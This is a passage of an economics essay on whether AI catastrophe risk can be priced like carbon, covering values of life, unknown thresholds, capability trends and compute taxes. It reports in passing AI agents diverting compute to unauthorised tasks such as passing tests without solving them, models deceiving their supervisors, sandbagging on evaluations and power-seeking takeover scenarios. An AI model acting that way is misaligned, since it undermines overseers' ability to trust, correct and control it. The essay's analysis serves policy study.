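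Even the first answer depends heavily on the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living. The results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level, which would be little more than a dollar a year for an average American. By that measure, people already have nearly all the welfare that money can buy, so they have almost no reason to take risks for more. If people consumed only 50 times that level, the same formula would put the acceptable risk at about 1%.

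Growiec and Prettner also calculated how much consumption people would give up to avoid extinction. Even if every doubling of consumption adds the same welfare, people would permanently give up 87.5% of their yearly consumption to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and 92% to avoid certain extinction in 100 years. In the baseline, they would give up almost all of it.

The 87.5% cut in consumption is less extreme than it sounds because it applies to an economy growing at 30% a year, which would return people to their original consumption in seven years. In effect, they would accept a seven-year delay in getting rich. The figure cannot be compared with Jones's percentages of GDP, which are calculated for an ordinary economy. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate that it spent $50 million in 2020.

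### Objections to the totals

All these figures depend on how much safety spending reduces the risk, and estimates of that vary enormously. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that an extra $10 million could remove 1% of the existential risk from AI. In Jones's baseline, the same reduction takes about $900 billion, or 90,000 times as much, and neither figure comes from measurements.

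The economist Joshua Gans doubts that money can buy much safety. He argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically. The main loss would then be delayed benefits, which are not included in a safety budget.

Gans also reports an objection to valuing a life at $10 million. When Jones presented his work at a conference, Judy Chevalier, another economist, calculated from society's spending on preventing asteroid impacts that it values a life at about $750,000. Avoiding a 1% risk would then be worth $7,500 a person instead of $100,000. At that value, Jones's baseline spending falls to zero even without the correction for ten years of costs.

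However, spending on asteroids is a poor guide to how much people value their own lives, because protection from asteroids is a public good and each country can leave the work to others. The argument that AI risk is an externality predicts this kind of underspending, so the low figure may reflect free-riding more than a low value of life. The $10 million comes mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, where they bear the risk themselves. But those workers face small risks, and applying the figure to human extinction is a large extrapolation.

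Another objection is that there are cheaper ways to save lives. Charities that distribute malaria nets can save a life for roughly $5,000. If the world's 8 billion people face a 1% risk of extinction, removing 1% of that risk saves 800,000 lives on average. That costs $12.50 a life if 80,000 Hours is right about safety spending, and about $1.1 million a life in Jones's baseline. Whether AI safety spending saves lives more cheaply than malaria nets depends on how much it reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

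Health services often set stricter spending limits than the value of a statistical life implies. Shulman and Thornley tested their measures at $100,000 for each year of healthy life, and the benefits came to about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, the full set of measures would not be worth its cost unless it reduced the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. They object that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and dates from the mid-1990s.

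### From a total to a price per unit

Even a reliable estimate of the total damage would not be enough to set a Pigouvian tax, which should equal the marginal damage. Suppose AI companies carry out 100 large training runs this decade that together create a 1% risk of extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, removing that risk is worth $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. The marginal damage, however, is the harm from the 101st run, which depends on how the risk grows with the number of runs, n. The table shows three ways the risk could grow, all of which reach a total of 1% after 100 runs.

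| How risk grows | Risk after n runs, in % | Added by the 101st run | Tax on that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run adds the same | n / 100 | 0.01 points | $340 billion |
| Each run adds more than the last | n² / 10,000 | 0.02 points | $680 billion |
| Each run adds less than the last | 1 − 0.9ⁿ | 0.0000027 points | $90 million |

A tax of $680 billion per training run would stop any company from training another model, while a company that spends billions on a run could pay $90 million without changing its plans. A tax on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, has the same problem. Engineers often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). If each run uses 10²⁷ FLOP, taxes of $340 billion, $680 billion and $90 million per run come to $340, $680 and 9 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run might even lower the risk, for example by producing a model that is good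 at finding flaws in other models, and then the government should subsidise it.

To put a price on a tonne of carbon dioxide, climate economists need the slope of the damage curve and a climate model that converts tonnes into degrees of warming, as well as a total such as Barrage and Nordhaus's estimate that 3 °C of warming costs 3.1% of output. The equivalent for AI would be a function that converts training runs or FLOP into a probability of disaster, and nobody has estimated one.

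One crude estimate on an online forum puts the "offset" for employing an AI researcher at $45,000 a year. It starts with the 80,000 Hours figure of $10 million to remove 1% of the risk and multiplies it by 100 to get $1 billion for all of it. Dividing that among the world's 20,000 AI researchers gives $50,000 each, not $45,000. The estimate also assumes that the last 1% of the risk costs no more to remove than the first, that researchers share all the responsibility equally, and that the one-off $1 billion must be paid again every year.

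The larger problem is that the calculation includes neither a probability of extinction nor a value of life. It estimates the cost of preventing the harm, like the $12 filter in the paint example, but a tax should be based on the harm itself, which was $20 in that example. If $1 billion could eliminate the risk, governments should spend it directly.

Two papers from 2026 come closer to putting a value on AI risk, but neither gives a rate. One of them, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), lists catastrophic risk among AI's externalities, but its most detailed tax proposals cover data centres and the payroll taxes lost when AI replaces workers. It names measurement as one of the main difficulties.

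Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, calculates a marginal value for a hypothetical economy. Firms in this economy give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. As the total diverted capacity rises, so does the probability of a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output. Each investor treats that probability as fixed and so ignores their own contribution to it. In Pinter's example, one more unit of capacity costs 0.200 and returns 0.200 to the investor, but it is worth only 0.141 to society. The best amount of capacity for society is 14% below the market level.

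A Pigouvian tax requires a number like the gap of 0.059, but this one is in the model's own units of welfare and rests on illustrative parameters, and the disaster in the model leaves survivors. When Pinter divided the economy into two sectors, a small charge on capacity in one sector raised welfare, while a charge on the other lowered it. For example, making devices more plentiful could raise the price of software enough to draw the software firms' agents back to useful work. Pinter notes that setting real tax rates would require "precise empirical calibration".

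### Pricing disasters as insurers price terrorism

Another approach starts from particular disasters. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the American government copy an exercise it already runs for terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government shares the cost of extreme terrorist losses with insurers. The Treasury has collected data from those insurers every year since 2016, and all but the smallest have had to take part since 2017. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks each insurer what it would lose.

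In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash and the types of building affected. Insurers estimate property damage, lost business and disability claims, then work out how much they and the government would each pay. One such estimate, for an attack on nuclear power plants, came to more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

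*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first difficulty with AI is listing what could go wrong, before anyone can attach probabilities. Climate scientists know which quantities to watch, such as temperature and sea level, and have models that connect them to harm. Many possible AI disasters have never happened, and no one has thought of them yet. The paper therefore proposes that one team keep writing detailed scenarios while a separate team of underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, because people who invent a disaster may find it too convincing.

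The 2026 proposal also aims to restrain both exaggeration and complacency. A vague fear of AI is hard to dismiss, but an underwriter can ask how a specific attack would work and how long repairs would take. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that an AI disaster could spread across the world and set off others, which would make it much harder to model than a bomb. But they argue that many AI disasters would do familiar kinds of damage, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in autumn 2001.

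The exercise suits cyberattacks and infrastructure failures better than extinction, which would leave no insurers or claimants. The terrorism version estimates only what an attack would cost if it happened. An AI version could give a government a credible estimate of the cost of, say, a month without electricity in Texas. Charging a developer on that basis would still require an estimate of how much its next model changes the probability of the blackout.

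## Whether AI risk has a damage function

To charge a developer for the harm its next model may cause, a government would need to know how harm depends on capability. Climate economists use a damage function to describe how losses depend on warming. Those losses rise gradually, so a small error in a carbon tax has small consequences.

Critics of the comparison object that the worst AI risk has no such curve. Models might do little extra harm as they become more capable, until they reach a level at which people permanently lose control of them, and nobody knows where that level is. Newman, who thought AI harms mostly grow in small steps, made an exception for this risk and concluded that any fixed limit, such as a ban on models with more than a trillion parameters, would be arbitrary.

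### Cowen's request for a model

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained more broadly on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023 that 20 years of discussion had not produced an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world. He had asked well-informed people for one. Covid and climate change, he said, have many models that anyone can inspect and that researchers test against data. He also thought that people worried about AI were too willing to give the state more power to reduce a far from certain risk, according to the episode description in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023).

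*Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relayed Cowen's request and drew several answers. One commenter had built a small simulation in which AI systems' alignment with human aims first improved, then fell rapidly once the systems became better at deceiving people than people were at supervising them. Cowen and the commenter agreed that the simulation was cool but not evidence. Another commenter thought any mathematics would be a pretence of knowledge, since nobody knows which technical path AI will take or what goals an advanced system would have. A third pointed to an existing model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

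Carlsmith had split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and given each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in highly damaging ways | 65% |
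| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The commenter who mentioned the model doubted that a chain of this kind suits the subject. That doubt is reasonable, because multiplying the probabilities of many steps produces a low estimate, which is misleading if disaster can also happen without some of those steps.

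The model meets half of Cowen's request. A sceptic can inspect it and name the step they reject, but its inputs are judgements and nobody can test the resulting probability against data. It also gives one probability for the whole period and does not show how that probability changes as capability grows. Later economic models do not fill these gaps. Growiec and Prettner's formula for the probability of doom is another chain of steps, and Leigh's function p(A, D) includes capability but has no numbers attached. Cowen's claim that no model exists is out of date, but his complaint about data still holds at the end of 2026.

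Cowen had also argued that AI, like the printing press, is too uncertain to forecast, and that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that total uncertainty gives no reason to expect a good outcome. If astronomers saw a 100-mile alien starship approaching, people would not conclude that it was safe just because they could not predict what it would do. Past cases do not settle the matter, because people can choose the cases they like. About a hundred major inventions have not wiped out humanity, but Alexander counted a dozen or so times when a more intelligent species of human replaced its predecessor.

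This argument is a good answer to anyone who treats a missing damage function as zero damage, which is also the mistake in leaving carbon out of a cost-benefit analysis, but it does not provide a damage function. Alexander's 33% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is as much a judgement as any of Carlsmith's estimates.

### A cliff in an unknown place

An unknown threshold is less of an obstacle to a price than it appears. Suppose that x measures AI capability and that a catastrophe with loss L follows as soon as x passes some threshold. If everyone knew the threshold, the sensible policy would be a ban just short of it. If nobody knows it, a planner has to work with F(x), the probability that the threshold is at or below x. Then

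expected damage = L × F(x)

marginal damage = L × f(x)

where f(x), the slope of F, measures how much of the probability lies close to x.

Suppose crossing the threshold causes damage L = 100, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. The probability that capability x crosses it is then F(x) = x/10, and expected damage is 10x. Actual damage will be either 0 or 100, but each extra unit of capability adds 10 to expected damage, so a Pigouvian tax of 10 per unit would be correct.

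That tax depends entirely on the guess about the threshold. The next table adds two more guesses. In the second row, the threshold is more likely to be high than low, with f(x) = x/50. In the third, it lies somewhere between 4 and 6.

| Guess about the threshold | Expected damage at 5 | Marginal damage at 2 | At 5 | At 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| More likely to be high | 25 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
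| Between 4 and 6 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

People who agree on the expected damage can still disagree about the tax. At a capability of 5, the guesses in the first and third rows both give expected damage of 50, but one implies a tax of 10 and the other a tax of 50. At a capability of 2, the third guess implies no tax.

Large steps between models make this worse. Each tonne of carbon dioxide is a small addition, so a government can set the charge from the marginal damage alone. A developer might go from a capability of 3 to 7 in a single release. If the threshold lies between 4 and 6, the marginal damage at 3 is zero, but the release makes catastrophe certain. The correct charge is L × [F(7) − F(3)], which equals the full loss of 100.

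It would also be too late to correct AI policy after crossing the threshold. With climate change, economists can measure the harm from the first degree of warming and revise their curve before the second. If AI reaches a capability of 5 without harm, we learn only that the threshold is higher than 5. If the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, it must now be between 5 and 10, so the marginal damage doubles to 20. If AI reaches 9 without harm, the marginal damage is 100. Under this assumption, the tax should rise after every safe release, just when voters have most reason to think that the earlier warnings were wrong.

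### The dismal theorem

Fixing L at 100 also avoids the difficulty that the worst outcomes may have no upper limit. Weitzman analyzed this case in a result he called the dismal theorem.

1. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In the formula that many economists use, its value rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero.
2. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Extreme responses are outside all human experience, so the evidence cannot rule them out.
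3. An analyst who knew how widely the possible outcomes were spread could use a bell curve, on which extreme outcomes quickly become negligible. One who must also estimate the spread from limited data gets a distribution with a fat tail, on which they stay much more likely.
4. As outcomes get worse, the harm can then grow faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite.

Suppose disasters become one-fifth as likely with each tenfold increase in harm. A disaster ten times as bad then adds twice as much to the expected loss, one 100 times as bad adds four times as much, and the sum grows without limit. If disasters instead became one-twentieth as likely with each tenfold increase, each increase would add half as much as the one before, and the sum would be finite.

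Weitzman pooled 22 studies and inferred a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by more than 7 °C. After adding the gases that thawing permafrost might release, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, figures he called "unbelievably crude". The evidence has since improved, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment put the top of its 90% range for warming from a doubling at 5 °C, excluding the permafrost effect.

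Because nobody can pay an infinite price, Weitzman capped the loss with something like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilisation as a whole. The answer then depends on the cap. Frank (2017) notes in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* that Weitzman doubted anyone could give a particular cap a sound ethical basis.

Nordhaus replied that the theorem's assumptions lead to absurd choices. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under the formula in the first step, humanity should pay even if the probability of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat the end of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. If 8 billion lives are worth $10 million each, for example, the loss is $80 quadrillion, and deflecting the asteroid is worthwhile only if the chance of impact is above 1 in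 8,000.

He also showed that a fat tail is not enough to produce the result. Let c be consumption and suppose that, near zero, its probability density is proportional to c to the power k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Let α measure how fast the value of a dollar rises as people get poorer. The expected loss of welfare is finite when

k + 2 − α > 0

so it is finite for k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but infinite for k = 1 and α = 3.5. Nordhaus looked for evidence of the infinite case and did not find it. Ancient climates put a limit on how strongly temperatures respond to greenhouse gases, and the record of past economic disasters did not have a fat enough tail.

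The infinite version of the theorem matters little for AI, because extinction would kill a finite number of living people and the loss therefore has a cap. The median researcher in the survey that Leigh used put the risk at 5% or 10%, so the argument doesn't depend on a remote tail. A person who puts the risk at one in 10²⁰ can ignore it, because eliminating that chance of an $80 quadrillion loss is worth less than a tenth of a cent. The cap is much higher for anyone who also counts all the future people who would never exist, and minute probabilities can then dominate again. Shulman and Thornley left future people out for this reason.

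Weitzman's more general point does apply. When experience cannot bound the probability of disaster, the result depends mostly on that probability and on the cap. Discounting matters less for AI than for climate because the feared losses are closer. Using a discount rate of 2% instead of 5% multiplies the present value of a loss a century away by 18, but that of a loss 20 years away by less than two.

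Nordhaus's reassurance is harder to apply to AI, which has no equivalent of the ancient climates he used to limit the tail. But he also argued that if no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they are irrelevant to the choice of policy, however terrible they are, and this does apply to AI. A measure to reduce AI risk is worth paying for only to the extent that it lowers the probability of disaster, and that reduction can't be inferred from the size of L.

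### Climate damage functions are also disputed

Climate economists chose the shape of their damage functions largely for convenience. A quadratic curve is easy to work with and rises faster than a straight line, as most of them expect damage to do. Frank, citing Weitzman and the economist Robert Pindyck, writes that nobody has proposed a deeper scientific reason for it. Economists estimate damage from small variations around recent temperatures, for example by comparing a country's output in warm and cool years, and must extrapolate to a much hotter world. Of the three models that informed the Obama administration's carbon price, FUND was the most optimistic. Up to about 3.5 °C of warming, its damage estimates fell outside the 95% probability range of PAGE, another of the three.

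Allowing for catastrophe widens the disagreement. In 2011 the economist Simon Dietz ran the PAGE model with fat tails, assuming only that no disaster could destroy more than 99% of consumption. Frank reports that Dietz's average estimates ranged from $224 to $445 a tonne, while the government's comparable estimate from the same model was $43, though part of the difference came from Dietz's lower discount rates. In one case, his 5%–95% range was $21 to $1,862.

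Newer estimates still differ widely. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig used changes in global temperature, whereas most earlier studies used changes in national temperatures. They found that one degree of warming cuts world output by 12% and put the social cost of carbon above $1,000 a tonne. In the same year, Barrage and Nordhaus put it at $50 a tonne on the optimal path.

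Another 2024 estimate, by Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues in *Nature*, implied that high emissions would cut world income by about 62% by 2100. Critics found that much of this loss came from faulty data from Uzbekistan, and that removing the country reduced the estimate to about 23%. The journal retracted the paper in December 2025. The episode is embarrassing for climate economics, but it also supports Cowen's distinction. Critics could find the error because the estimate used data, whereas Carlsmith's 40% has no dataset to check.

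Climate change also has unknown thresholds. In 2010 Nordhaus listed the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and a reversal of Atlantic currents among the possible tipping points, and said that economists had barely studied them. Economists now model tipping points in much the same way as the formula L × F(x). David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the irreversible loss of Greenland's ice begins somewhere between 0.8 and 3 °C of warming. A modeller can assign probabilities to thresholds across that range and add the expected loss to the damage function, so the function's smooth curve is partly an average over abrupt losses. Dietz and three co-authors did this for eight tipping points in 2021, which raised the social cost of carbon by about a quarter.

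Climate change and AI, then, both involve an unknown threshold. Climate scientists can narrow the range for Greenland's threshold by studying physics and past warm periods. The ice would take many centuries to melt, and people would still be able to respond after it was gone. For AI, estimates of the total risk run from zero to well above 10%, and no measurement has yet ruled out either end.

### How fast capability is growing

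A government also has to set its price before the situation changes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress with a time horizon. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, since models are usually several times faster than people.

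In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, horizons double 3.3 times a year, which is about a tenfold increase. If a law takes a year to pass, rules designed for models with a three-hour horizon will first apply to models with a 30-hour one. A year's delay in climate policy makes far less difference, adding about 0.02 °C of warming at emissions of 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

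The pace may not last. After an earlier METR update, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that a slower rate would return in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026, the slower rate had not yet returned.

However, a tenfold increase in the time horizon does not mean a tenfold increase in capability, let alone in danger. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the tenfold step from three minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. The level of the horizon is also uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that it rose from about five hours to about 12 between two Claude models released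 two and a half months apart, but the 95% range for the second was 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate is less uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

The philosophical difficulty is that capability has no natural unit. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. He points out that if hours of time horizon were the right unit, the step between those two Claude models would exceed all earlier progress.

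This affects the price directly. Suppose the threshold for catastrophe lies between a horizon of one hour and one of 1,024 hours, ten doublings apart. A planner who spreads the probability evenly over the hours gives a 1.6% chance that the threshold lies between 16 and 32 hours, while one who spreads it evenly over the doublings gives 10%. Both could say they had assumed nothing about where the threshold is. A better unit would not settle which estimate to use, because the price depends on the chance that the threshold lies between the old model's horizon and the new one's, and that chance is the same in any unit.

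Some evidence suggests that the horizons overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, compares forecasts derived from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, compared with company figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. OpenAI's figure was also growing much more slowly than the forecasts. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messy tasks.

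The right measure depends on the harm. Office work is full of unclear goals and missing context, so Naam's figures are probably the better guide to how soon AI will replace researchers. Breaking into a computer is closer to METR's tasks, because the goal is clear and the attacker can tell at once whether the attempt succeeded.

### Jumps in test scores

Cybersecurity has also produced some of the most abrupt results. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute said the speed of progress had surprised it.

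A jump like this can come from steady progress. Suppose that an attack has 50 steps and fails if any one of them fails.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A model whose reliability at each step of a long task improves from 90% to 99% can go from almost never completing the task to completing it more often than not. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that many apparent leaps in language models arise this way. When they replaced all-or-nothing scores with ones that gave partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared. Broader trends have also been fairly steady. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt noted that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jump, though the doubling time for the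 length of tasks models can complete had fallen to about 135 days from a long-run figure of about 210.

Damage can rise abruptly even when the underlying capabilities improve smoothly. In a 50-step attack on a hospital, for example, the hospital loses its records only if the attacker completes every step. If harm depends on complete success, the damage function can be as steep as the test score, which would also strengthen the case for a limit on quantity over a tax.

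Cyber damage across a whole economy should still grow more gradually than a model's score on one test. Some networks take five steps to break into and others take 500, so the weakest fall first and total losses build up as models improve. Insurers and governments can see those losses and respond. If loss of control over AI happens only once and to everyone, there are no separate losses to average over, so the damage may not build up gradually in the same way.

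### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether an AI catastrophe has to be a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She describes an accumulative alternative, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption make each other worse and weaken institutions over many years. A shock that society would have survived with stronger institutions then causes a permanent collapse.

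AI harm that accumulates from many models resembles climate change much more closely than harm from a single model does. Many developers contribute, no one model makes a decisive difference, and the early harms are visible. Economists could estimate a damage function for some of these harms from ordinary data, such as losses to fraud or the cost of hospital shutdowns, and update it each year. A government that set too low a price on the harms would have time to raise it.

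The resemblance is still incomplete because AI harms don't add to one stock, as carbon dioxide from every source does. A fake video and a hacked power station have no common unit, and the harm from each may depend on how much of the other has already happened. Adding up separate losses would miss this interaction, which turns smaller harms into a catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Her scenario also ends in a threshold, because slow weakening leads to sudden collapse.

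One difference favours AI, because the accumulated danger can shrink while development continues, provided that repairs outpace new damage. A large share of the carbon dioxide that a power plant emits today will still be in the air in a century, whatever governments do about later emissions. By contrast, a company can patch a vulnerable network within days, and a country can rebuild a weakened institution, though that takes much longer.

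## What could stand in for a tonne of carbon

A government that wants to charge for AI harm needs something to measure, like tonnes of carbon, whether the harm arrives suddenly or builds up over years. A regulator could measure training compute, total compute including later use, the size of the model and its training data, the output a company sells, or what the model can do in tests.

The governor of California asked a group of academics how to set such thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking when each number becomes available, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. The table applies these checks to the five candidates. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it reads and writes.

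| Unit | How to count it | When the number is available | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips × speed × time, or a formula based on the model's size and data | Before training | Cloud companies, or inspectors in a developer's own data centre |
| All compute, including use | Total chip-hours spent on AI | Continuously | The same, if they can tell AI from other work |
| Parameters and training data | The developer's own files | Before training | Anyone, for a published model's parameters; almost nobody, for data |
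| Tokens sold | Customers' bills | After release | Tax auditors |
| Measured capability | Standard tests | After training | Testers with access to the model |

### The candidates

Engineers estimate that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider can reach a similar figure from a cloud bill, because cloud companies charge by the chip-hour. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second for 90 days, the total is 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is the closest AI equivalent to calculating a power plant's emissions from its fuel receipts. A developer that owns its data centres receives no such bill, so inspectors would need site access or monitoring devices in the chips.

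Counting the compute for using models, as well as for training them, would make the total much larger. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing 47 trillion tokens would take the Llama model as much compute as its training did. If a billion people each received 1,000 tokens a day, it would reach that number in 47 days. A charge on all compute would therefore fall mostly on ordinary conversations, but it would have the advantage of covering the extra capability a model gains by working longer on a problem.

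Parameters are easy to count but hard to compare across models. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, while the Llama model uses all of its parameters for each token. Training data is a worse measure because, according to Bommasani and colleagues, outsiders may be unable to observe its size.

Companies already meter the tokens they sell. But a tax on tokens has the same fault as the tax on tins of paint, because it would charge the same amount for a token of a cake recipe as for a token of malware. A developer could also reduce the tax by splitting text into fewer, longer tokens, and would pay nothing for a powerful model it kept for its own research.

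Measured capability is closest to the harm. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 159 eleven months later. The uncertainty ranges for some models overlap, such as GPT-5 Pro (148.9 to 152.5) and Gemini 3 Pro (151.3 to 155.1). If a tax rose with each point, an auditor could not be sure which model's developer owed more.

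*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives further reasons why capability tests are hard to use in law. Evaluators have no standard method, test questions leak into training data, developers could train a model to do badly on purpose, and a failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer also learns a model's score only after training it, too late for a tax to influence the decision to train, whereas a power plant's operator knows the price of a carbon permit before burning the coal.

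### Compute compared with carbon dioxide

Lawmakers have used training compute more than any other candidate, so it is the one to check against the five properties that make carbon dioxide easy to price.

Compute is measurable, though less cleanly than carbon. Chemistry determines how much carbon dioxide comes from a tonne of coal, whereas measuring training compute requires lawyers to decide what counts as training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists some of the choices: whether to count the compute a developer uses when one model writes training data for another, whether to count compute twice when a failed run has to restart, and whether all use of a model that keeps learning after release is training. Most published estimates count only the final run of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict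 text. The European Union's AI Act also counts later stages and the production of artificial training data.

Equal amounts of compute do not cause equal harm. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with a frontier language model, and more dangerous tools can also take very little. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Some were known poisons, and others were new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. A price per FLOP high enough to restrain such work would ruin a company training a chatbot.

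The harm from training runs does not add up the way warming does. A hundred runs of 10²⁴ FLOP may produce a hundred mediocre models, while one run of 10²⁶ produces a model more capable than any of them. When a writer proposed a tax on large models in 2023, a commenter on an online forum raised the related objection that a thousand motorists do a thousand times as much harm as one, but the first company to reach a new level of capability adds far more risk than those that later match it.

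Suppose each unit of capability adds 10 to expected damage, as in the earlier example of an unknown threshold. One developer moves the frontier from 5 to 6, and four rivals then match it, each using as much compute as the leader. On the commenter's assumption, the leader added 10 and the rivals added nothing. A compute tax that raised the correct total of 10 would charge each of the five companies 2. The leader would pay a fifth of what it should, and the rivals would pay for harm they did not cause.

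The commenter suggested charging only models at least 30% as large as the biggest so far, with a levy that rises with size above that threshold. But because probably fewer than five companies, and at most 20, are seriously competing, the commenter thought it would be simpler to require an international body's permission for each model larger than any before it.

This objection is right about the leader but understates the risk from its rivals. A second developer may be more careless than the first, or may publish its model for anyone to modify. If a rival would have reached the same level two months later anyway, the leader has added only two months of extra risk, so its share is also smaller than it looks. Working out the right charge would mean estimating what every other company would have done, which isn't necessary for a tonne of carbon dioxide.

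A trained model persists, as carbon dioxide does, but the compute used to train it does not measure how widely it spreads. The Llama model takes up about 810 gigabytes in a common format, which a fast home connection can download in two hours. A copy can do everything the original can and takes almost no further compute to make. If a developer publishes a model or a thief steals it, nobody can recall the copies.

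### How quickly compute becomes a worse measure

The fifth property of carbon dioxide is a nearly constant ratio of warming to total emissions. Compute lacks an equivalent property because developers learn to get more capability from each FLOP every year. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or a sixteenfold increase in three years.

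Patel and Han (2026) give a newer, lower estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data increased compute efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs increased it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, a doubling every 13 months.

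Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the threshold in European law, so the result may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models, and that better designs helped mainly by making enormous runs possible. Even at their slower pace, a tax per FLOP would have to rise almost sevenfold in three years to charge the same amount for the same capability.

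The best recent evidence from a frontier developer is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published the record in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a measure that all developers could share. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

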